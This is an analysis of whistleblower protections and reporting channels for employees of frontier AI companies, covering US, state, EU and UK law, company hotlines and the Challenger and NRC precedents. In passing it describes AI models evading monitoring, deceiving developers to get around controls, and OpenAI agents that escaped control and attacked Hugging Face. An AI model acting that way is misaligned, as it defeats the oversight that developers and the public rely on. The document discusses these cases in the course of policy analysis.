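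An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could take her case to a jury in federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back and twice her lost pay with interest.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis that AIWI published, they argue that an employee would have to establish both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate, that nobody knows what an appropriate response is, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The Whistleblower Protection Act does not require employees to establish an inadequate response.

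Some of this overstates the problem. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the company failed to respond appropriately, and the word "appropriately" lets her argue that a cosmetic response was not enough. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Coons's office, describes the clause simply as covering "failures to respond", which would be worse for her. Tying a warning to the company's conduct also has some merit, because an investigator can check that conduct.

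But read literally, the clause leaves out the most useful kind of report, the first warning of a danger. An employee who finds a danger and tells her manager the same day isn't reporting a failure to respond, because nobody has had time to respond. The company could fire her the next day and argue that the act didn't apply. Congress could fix this by deleting the words about failing to respond, or by applying them only to reports made outside the company.

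Bullock and Arnold think the bill would probably not protect employees who report fears of "highly speculative future harms". Deleting the disputed words wouldn't change that, because an employee would still have to show that the danger was substantial and specific.

Gitau and colleagues identify other gaps. Staff of an outside evaluator may test a model under an agreement with the developer without being its employees or contractors, and the bill may not protect them from the developer. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because of a similar gap in coverage for employees of a listed company's private subsidiaries. The bill also doesn't mention immigration status or unvested equity. An employee on a work visa may lose the right to stay in the country along with her job, and unvested equity can be worth far more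 to an employee than double pay.

Even a protected employee has to show that her disclosure contributed to the company's action against her. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Under the bill, she would need to show only that a protected disclosure was a contributing factor. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Gitau and colleagues would also have courts presume retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a disclosure, unless the employer shows otherwise.

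The bill has many supporters but has made little progress. *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote in its favour to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate's 50–46 vote then fell short of the 60 votes needed to begin debating the defence bill (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). The defence bill was still stalled in early November.

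In late September Grassley tried and failed to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual vote but that any single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

A broader House proposal, the Great American AI Act, also contained whistleblower protections when it was released as a draft in June. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the stronger of the two. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft and later divided it into separate bills. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules for frontier developers. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the act would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans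 for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review.

These duties could protect employees even without a whistleblower clause. Section 1102.5 already covers reports of federal violations, so each new federal duty gives Californian employees another kind of violation they can safely report. But the FRONTIER Act could also displace state safety laws, and it matters a great deal whether SB 53's protection for warnings about lawful dangers would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of 1 December, Trahan was reworking the act to override only less stringent state laws and might go ahead without Obernolte. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

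### Trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements

A law against retaliation forbids a company from punishing an employee at work. She may also worry that the company will sue her, because much of what she knows about a training run is probably a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret. Wrongfully disclosing a trade secret can lead to a lawsuit or even a criminal charge.

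Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given employees immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. LawAI explains that the immunity therefore doesn't cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law.

This could also be a problem for Grassley's bill, which protects a "lawful act" of providing information about a danger but doesn't extend the trade-secret immunity to cover such disclosures. If the engineer gave a regulator the design of a dangerous but legal training run, her employer could argue that she disclosed a trade secret without immunity, that her act was therefore unlawful, and that the bill doesn't protect her. A court might well reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.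 Until then, she would be safer describing the danger without disclosing the design.

The law has good reason to limit protection for disclosing trade secrets. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone who had access to them. The EU's Whistleblower Directive takes a different approach, treating the disclosure of a trade secret as lawful if the report meets the directive's other conditions, which can include those for going public.

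Non-disclosure agreements are a separate obstacle. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against genuine whistleblowers, but an employee can't know in advance whether a court will refuse, and risks being sued. Under Grassley's bill, no contract could waive the rights it creates. SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, and the EU and Britain have similar rules.

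Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to go further and prohibit companies from doing anything to impede disclosures, as the securities regulator's rules already do for reports to it. This seems right, because an unenforceable clause still deters an employee who believes it is binding. But all these rules protect only the disclosures that each statute covers, so an employee in California who takes a legal but frightening test result to a newspaper still breaks her agreement.

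### A 5 per cent chance of losing control

Suppose an employee reports that, in her view, her company's next training run carries a 5 per cent chance of loss of control, meaning that the model would escape the company's control and people might die as a result. The run is legal, and she has no evidence that the company has broken any rule. She is sincere and has seen earlier models evade monitoring. Courts have decided few cases like hers, so most of the answers below are judgements about how the law's wording would apply.

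| Law | What she must believe | If she tells a manager or the right authority | If she tells a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Whistleblower Protection Act (if she worked for the government) | Reasonably, that the danger is substantial and specific | Doubtful at 5%; better if the run is imminent | Same test, unless the law requires secrecy |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Reasonably, that the company committed fraud or broke securities rules | No | No |
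| California, section 1102.5 | With reasonable cause, that someone broke a law | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | With reasonable cause, that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger | Possibly, if managing such risks is part of her job | No |
| Illinois | In good faith, that the danger is substantial and specific | Probably | No |
| New York | Reasonably, that the danger is substantial and specific | Doubtful at 5% | No |
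| EU directive and AI Act | On reasonable grounds, that there is a breach or likely breach | Probably not | Probably not |
| United Kingdom | Reasonably, that people are or are likely to be endangered | Possibly, if a 5% risk counts as endangerment | Possibly, under stricter conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Reasonably, that the company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Doubtful at 5% | No |

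No statute in the table sets a minimum probability, so her estimate of 5 per cent doesn't qualify her for protection under any of them, and the company's lawyers could use it to argue that the harm is improbable. She would be better off describing how she saw the earlier models evade monitoring, why the same controls would probably fail again, and when the run is due to start.

The answers change much more if she can also make a claim about the company's conduct. Suppose the company's safety framework required a containment test before the run, and she reasonably believes that the company skipped it. In California, section 1102.5 would protect her whatever her job was, even if another team turned out to have done the test. Grassley's bill would not count a breach of California's law as an AI violation, since it covers only federal law, but the skipped test would be good evidence that the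 company had failed to respond appropriately to the danger.

If she puts both claims in one memo, the company may argue that it fired her over the 5 per cent claim, not the skipped test. In California, it would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. She can make the company's argument harder by reporting the skipped test first, in a separate document.

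## How well do channels inside the company work?

Suppose the engineer wants to report that the last three models evaded monitoring and that training continued without the fix the safety framework required. Her manager can find out in an hour whether another team approved an exception, while a regulator might need months to get the same records. The company can also pause a training run the same afternoon. If it deals with the problem itself, no rival or hostile government learns how its monitoring failed.

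These are good reasons to start inside the company, and most people seem to. According to *Call on AI Companies*, three-quarters of those who received awards from the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter internally. But they all eventually went to the regulator, so we can't tell from this how often companies solve such problems themselves.

### From the manager to the board

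In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a new version of its Raising Concerns Policy, which treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, including intentionally breaking the company's rules on AI safety. When an employee reports misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether a violation occurred. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives the employee an update within 30 days.

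An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that a model could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI prefers employees to discuss these concerns with colleagues first, because judging them takes a lot of context. If that doesn't help, the employee can go to the Compliance team or write to the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that Compliance manages. Compliance then consults subject experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, it can stop there; otherwise, it can pass the concern upwards.

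| Who considers the concern | What they can do | Possible conflict of interest | What the policy promises to tell the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Fix the problem or pass it on | May have approved the work or have a launch to meet | Nothing specific |
| Compliance, with subject experts | Close the concern or pass it upwards | Works for the company, and the experts may have helped make the decision | When the review has ended |
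| Senior leaders and the internal Safety Advisory Group | Change the decision | Answer for the company's launches and revenue | Nothing specific |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Delay a release | Depends largely on the executives for information | Nothing specific |

The policy states that this review is not a formal investigation. So an engineer who thinks the next model could kill everyone can learn whether the right people have considered her argument, but nobody has to tell her whether she is right, or why not. This makes some sense, since a compliance officer can't settle a question that divides AI researchers. But if the chief executive hears her argument and rejects it, the process has still done everything it was meant to do.

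Her claim about the missing fix could fall into either category. The policy lists noncompliance with OpenAI's safety framework as a safety concern, but an intentional breach would also be misconduct. If she has reason to think the breach was intentional, she should report it as misconduct, because she would then get an investigator and a deadline.

Who sat on the board's committee has also mattered. When the *Right to Warn* letter appeared in June 2024, OpenAI pointed to its hotline and this committee, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Altman was then on the committee, so an employee worried about his decisions would have been appealing partly to him. He left it that September.

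AIWI made 13 recommendations on OpenAI's previous policy. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) judged that the new version addressed eight of them at least partly, and called it the most comprehensive policy from any frontier developer. AIWI still found no appeal for an employee who disagrees with the outcome, no direct route to the board's committee, and no assurance that Compliance is independent of executives. It counted the new deadlines as a major improvement, but they apply only to misconduct. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises only to tell the employee once the review is over.

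### What other companies have published, and what California requires

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for safety concerns: an alert system for emergencies involving harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has published its rules for the anonymous channel, but AIWI points out that they cover only breaches of the framework and that the company's policies on other misconduct were not public. An employee who believes that Anthropic is endangering humanity while fully following its framework has no breach to report through the anonymous channel, but she can raise her concern in the forum.

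Less is public about the other companies. In a survey response printed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private. It explained in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that the policy applied only to its own employees. This is a poor reason, because someone deciding whether to join xAI would want to read the policy first, and outsiders can't check whether the company follows it. By late January 2026, according to AIWI, Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't published their policies either.

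SB 53 requires large developers to do some of this whether or not they publish a policy. As Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains, they must let covered employees anonymously report catastrophic risks and breaches of the law. They must update the employee every month on any investigation and the company's response. Every quarter, they must give a summary of the reports and responses to all officers and directors except those accused in a report.

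An employee can use the channel if they believe in good faith that the danger exists, according to the official summary on Plural Policy. The same law requires "reasonable cause" for protection against retaliation, which is a stricter test, so an employee could be allowed to use the channel without being sure of protection afterwards.

These duties apply only to developers that pass thresholds for computing power and revenue. In late January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to pass them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy mentions neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly summaries, though the company may still provide both.

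The quarterly summaries are probably more valuable than the monthly updates. They tell directors about a concern even if Compliance has closed it, which makes it harder for one manager to suppress. The monthly updates prevent the silence that Saunders feared, but a company can comply by writing every month that it is still investigating.

### Evidence from ordinary hotlines

No one has published data on how often internal channels at AI companies resolve safety concerns. The best evidence comes from other industries, and much of it comes from NAVEX, which sells hotline software, including the software Anthropic uses for its anonymous channel.

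Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. They summarised an earlier draft in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). In that draft, companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between companies) had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements.

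This doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. In the same data, companies that used their hotlines more were also more profitable, and in a subsample, companies with weak governance used theirs less. A well-run company may simply have both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Still, the result is good evidence that executives who treat a large number of complaints as a sign of trouble are mistaken.

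NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025. At the median organisation, investigators found 44 per cent of allegations wholly or partly correct, excluding those with too little information to judge. The rate was 50 per cent when employees gave their names and 34 per cent when they didn't. One reason may be that investigators can't easily ask anonymous reporters questions. At the median organisation, only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters logged back in.

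Staying anonymous is especially hard for the engineer, because only a few people know how the models evaded monitoring. Her manager may guess who wrote the report if she describes the evasion precisely, but Compliance may be unable to check the report without those details.

Investigators upheld 74 per cent of reports about data privacy, 69 per cent of those about product quality and safety, and 32 per cent of those about discrimination. They can often settle a product complaint from records or an inspection, but a discrimination complaint depends on why someone acted as they did. A report that the company skipped a safety test is much more like a product complaint, so the engineer has some reason to expect that a competent investigator could confirm it.

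We can learn almost nothing from the data about her fear of extinction. NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if it proves correct, and nobody can establish in advance that a future model will kill everyone. Also, a company that ignores warnings about harassment will sooner or later face a lawsuit and may then learn to take the next warning seriously, but it could not learn from ignoring a correct warning about extinction.

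The people who run hotlines also get little practice with such claims. The median organisation in NAVEX's data received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, or about 80 a year for a company with 5,000 staff. If those reports were like the ones Stubben and Welch studied, about 45 would be about harassment, discrimination and other personnel matters.

Some hotlines hardly work. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested hotlines at almost 250 firms and ran into at least one obstacle in 20 per cent of cases, according to *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023). The obstacles included disconnected phone lines and emails that bounced.

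### Retaliation and two dismissals at OpenAI

In a 2024 survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries, 46 per cent of those who had raised concerns about misconduct said they suffered retaliation or some other disadvantage as a result (Institute of Business Ethics, *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation*, 2024). Jaeger reports that another international survey found the same figure in both 2020 and 2023. Rates vary a lot between countries, and the Institute of Business Ethics puts the 2024 figure for the UK at 29 per cent.

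Yet in NAVEX's data, investigators upheld only 16 per cent of retaliation complaints. Surveys may overstate retaliation, since employees can mistake an ordinary bad appraisal for punishment. Investigators may miss real cases, because managers seldom write down that they are punishing someone and the company is judging a complaint against itself. The surveys and hotlines also cover different people, so the true rate could lie between the two figures or outside them.

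AIWI warns that reporting internally may increase an employee's risk. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. To say which route is safer, we would also need to know how many people reported each way. If 95 per cent of all whistleblowers reported internally, for example, they would be suffering slightly less than their share of retaliation.

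Leopold Aschenbrenner's case shows how hard it is for outsiders to identify retaliation. He wrote a memo about weak security at OpenAI and sent it to the board after a serious incident. He believes the memo contributed to his dismissal in April 2024, which OpenAI attributed to a leak. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had first shown the memo to colleagues and some of the company's leaders. He also said the supposed leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive, and that sharing such drafts was normal at the company.

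OpenAI told the New York Times that his concerns had not led to his dismissal. It disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. If so, the board knew about the incident, though it may not have heard his wider criticisms.

Both accounts of the dismissal could be partly true. OpenAI might have disciplined anyone who shared that document, but punished them less severely if they hadn't also annoyed its leaders. Only the company's records and the people who made the decision could show whether that happened. Whether OpenAI's security was good enough in 2023 is a separate question, which a security expert could have answered without knowing why Aschenbrenner lost his job.

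OpenAI's current policy forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. But it doesn't list writing directly to board members as a way to raise concerns, so an employee who did that, as Aschenbrenner did, couldn't be certain that the policy applied. AIWI adds that such promises may not be enforceable in the United States, where most employers can dismiss people without giving a reason.

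The senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 had objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal, she doubted that the company could keep the sexual content away from teenagers. As in Aschenbrenner's case, an expert could test the safeguards without deciding why OpenAI fired her. But the timing of her firing may still discourage some of her former colleagues from raising objections.

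### Overruled through the right channel

Even if nobody retaliates, managers can hear a warning and make the wrong decision. Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. On 27 January 1986, its engineers learned that the next morning's launch would be in freezing weather. They feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended not launching below 12°C, the lowest temperature at any previous launch.

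NASA's managers attacked the reasoning, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. The engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson continued to object. A senior executive then told the vice-president of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

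The engineers had used the right channel, and they had reached people with the power to stop the launch. Boisjoly later testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. An engineer who objects to a training run is in the same position if her company will stop only after she shows that the model is dangerous. Thiokol's managers also had a customer, NASA, to please. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA's top decision-makers never heard about Thiokol's first recommendation or its engineers' continued opposition.

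The engineers could have presented more convincing evidence. They had found the worst damage after the coldest launch, but NASA's managers replied that O-rings had also been damaged on a warm day. The commission later looked at all the previous flights, including those with no damage, and found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at about 17°C or below, but on only three of the twenty at about 19°C or above. Thiokol and NASA already had these figures. An independent reviewer with a day to study them might have made the engineers' case better than the engineers did.

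Frontier developers have no comparable record of flights, and they can't estimate the risk of extinction from how often earlier models caused it. But they know how often their monitoring has failed and whether it fails more often as models become more capable. An internal reviewer could combine those results before the next training run.

### A panel for dissenters

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, gives its own staff an independent review of this kind through its Differing Professional Opinion programme. An employee who disagrees with a technical decision first discusses it with her managers. If they can't agree, she writes down the agency's position, her own view, and what could happen if the agency doesn't adopt her view.

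The agency then appoints a panel, usually three people who took no part in the decision, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the places. The panel interviews her, agrees with her on a statement of her concerns and examines the evidence. It sends its conclusions to a senior manager, who decides and explains the decision to her in writing. If she still disagrees, she can appeal to the head of the agency's staff, and she can ask the agency to publish the file when the case is over.

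In 2013 Michael Peck, a former chief inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the programme to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that key equipment could survive an earthquake on newly studied faults nearby. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. By then, the Associated Press had reported his objection. The agency published the file, so outsiders can read his argument and the panel's reply.

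Peck's claim resembles the engineer's more than a complaint about fraud does, because it was a disputed judgement about a rare disaster. The decade or so since without a damaging earthquake there doesn't show that the panel was right, since a dangerous plant could easily have gone as long without one. The programme is therefore hard to evaluate by its results. Some NRC employees have said that using it harmed their careers. The panel only advises, and the final decision rests with managers who may have supported the original position.

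Members of a panel at an AI company would also probably own shares in the company, whereas NRC staff don't profit from the reactors they license. The company could reduce this conflict of interest by appointing an outside expert under a confidentiality agreement. The engineer would benefit most from a written answer from people who had seen her evidence. If the panel found a mistake in her reasoning, she might change her mind. If it agreed that the company had no good evidence that its controls would work, the executives would have to explain to the board why they were going ahead.

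Such a review can take months, which is too slow if the training run starts next week. The NRC has a quicker procedure called non-concurrence. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can attach a written objection, and her managers must respond in writing before the responsible official signs. A frontier developer could use the same procedure for decisions to train or release a model. The chief executive and the board's committee would then receive the safety team's objections together with the recommendation to proceed. A manager couldn't withhold them from senior decision-makers, which is what happened to the engineers' objections the night before the Challenger launch.

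## What happens when a concern is taken outside the company?

Suppose the engineer's managers read her report that the last three models evaded monitoring but keep training without the fix. She can go to a state or federal agency, the European Commission, a member of Congress or a journalist, or she can resign and explain why in public. Hardly any of them could judge whether a later model might kill everyone, but several could find out whether the company skipped a step that its safety framework required.

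### California's attorney general and emergency office

Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue a developer for the penalties in SB 53. The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), sets them at up to $1 million per violation if a large developer doesn't comply with its own safety framework. That is a small sum for such a company, since the law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law doesn't expressly let the attorney general halt a training run.

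If an engineer reports a danger but no violation, the official who receives the report has no clear mandate to intervene, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The institute adds that the official's office needs access to specialists who can evaluate such reports.

The attorney general also runs a whistleblower hotline. His office must refer calls to the right authority and keep the names of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. But the attorney general may forward them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, so more than one office may read what the engineer sends.

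Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the incidents the law lists involve harm that has already happened, but one requires only that a model deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The three evasions might qualify. If they do and the company didn't report them, the engineer can tell the attorney general about a violation as well as a danger.

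She could also report the incidents to the emergency office herself, through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But the office only has to review reports from developers, and can ignore those from the public. It has no clear power to make a company change anything. SB 53 doesn't list the office among the recipients of protected warnings about dangers that break no law, so the attorney general is the safer choice.

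Neither office appears to have published how many reports it has received. The law requires annual figures, but the first aren't due until 1 January 2027, according to the state's register entry, Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The public can't obtain the incident reports themselves, and lawmakers may receive them with parts removed, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out. So outsiders will find it hard to learn whether a warning was right or what the state did about it.

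On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, using older laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had found. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* noted that no court has tested the allegations.

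OpenAI had disclosed the attack in July, so the state didn't need an employee to tell it what had happened, and there is no public sign that an employee prompted the suit. But someone who worked on the tests could be very useful now by telling investigators which logs to demand. Bonta's office asked for such information when it announced the suit, and had already asked for it in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

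Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without third-party oversight, according to the Tom's Hardware article *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court agreed, it would be using a power that neither Californian office has.

An earlier appeal to state officials may have had more effect. In April 2025, more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. OpenAI needed both officials' approval (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Less than two weeks later, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Other groups had objected too, so we can't tell how much the letter contributed.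 But the signatories appealed to officials who already had the power to block the restructuring, and they based their argument on OpenAI's charter and public statements, so they didn't need to disclose any secrets.

### The European AI Office

In November 2025 the European Commission opened a whistleblower tool for its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) reports that contractors, shareholders and board members can use it as well as employees. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can answer follow-up questions anonymously. The inbox helps only if they log back in, which most anonymous users of company hotlines don't do.

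The engineer would need to choose the right form, because the office also runs a general complaints tool that requires a name and does not cover the obligations of general-purpose model providers (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also make a company restrict a model in the European market or withdraw it, though this wouldn't directly stop a training run in California. It has more relevant expertise than most regulators, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

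In late August the office sent companies its first formal requests for information, including some about model security and independent testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It isn't publicly known whether a whistleblower contributed to either inquiry, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received.

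An employee in San Francisco can use the tool, but section 1102.5 covers violations of American law, so it probably wouldn't protect her if she reported a breach of the AI Act to Brussels. She would have to rely largely on anonymity.

### The securities regulator and Congress

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) exists to protect investors, and its rules forbid companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to SEC awards for successful tips. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

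The SEC's lawyers could assess this complaint by reading the agreements, without knowing anything about AI. The agency can fine companies, and it accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer. But it usually investigates in confidence, and it doesn't appear to have announced any penalty against OpenAI over the agreements. The company had begun dropping its non-disparagement terms before the complaint became public, so Vox's reporting is a more likely cause of that change.

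A single member of Congress can publicise a warning or a report but cannot order a company to do anything. Committees can subpoena documents and call experts. In California, section 1102.5 protects employees who testify about violations of law at a public body's hearing.

Insiders have had little trouble getting a hearing, but so far they have not obtained a federal law to protect them. William Saunders told a Senate hearing in September 2024 how OpenAI had used vested equity to keep departing staff quiet. Another witness, David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, warned that lobbyists got lawmakers to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A year later, late amendments to California's SB 53 removed contractors, board members and most employees who don't work on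 safety from its whistleblower protections. Senator Grassley's bill would protect many of these people but hasn't passed.

### Journalists

Journalists can publish within days and consult any expert willing to talk. But they can't compel a company to hand over a test log, and although they can promise to protect a source, they can't stop the company from looking for that person. If an article describes a meeting that only six people attended, the company has few people to suspect.

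The press has been most effective when it could show readers a document, as Vox did with the exit agreements. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a similar case, the leak of a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the commerce secretary convinced a court in Washington that the risk was imminent. Wiblin thought it unclear whether a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction the following year would be enough. After heavy criticism, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws.

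Wiblin argues that public pressure works partly because companies fear losing staff who conclude they are working for "the bad guys". It can also work faster than a government. But outsiders could read and understand both the bill and the exit agreements. Most readers of an article about a model's ability to evade monitoring would have to trust the source.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*). He said they were racing towards AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives". He claimed that the people building AI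 earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people who chose measured words for the press admitted in private that they were afraid. He thought American companies could agree to pace their work, but that stopping a global race might require expensive measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable (Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*).

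Coxon seems to have revealed nothing confidential about any model, test or security system. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he thinks he only said in public what AI researchers discuss privately. He did report what people had told him in private, but without naming them.

He also claimed less about the companies' conduct than his posts suggested. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. His statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" was therefore mostly a judgement about taking part in the race at all, and an investigator who found every safety test in order wouldn't have refuted it.

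Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so his warning is hard to dismiss as marketing for the company. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too. Like Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, giving up the Anthropic shares is evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that his forecast was right.

Several colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, told him in a reply that he was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Another Anthropic employee wrote, "Jacob took the group chat public," according to The Irish Times. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

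Mint reported that Anthropic did not respond directly at first. Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired his courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Other critics saw the resignation as part of a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the largest companies. Coxon said he made the decision to leave on his own, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Some of them later promoted his posts. The critics are therefore right that he had organised help with publicity, but this doesn't show that anyone else planned his departure.

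### What changed afterwards

Within a day, Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable, and Sam Altman quickly agreed. Coxon probably prompted them to speak that week, but both men might well have said much the same that autumn anyway. OpenAI had already paused some training over safety concerns, and Amodei had signed the July letter about pacing AI development.

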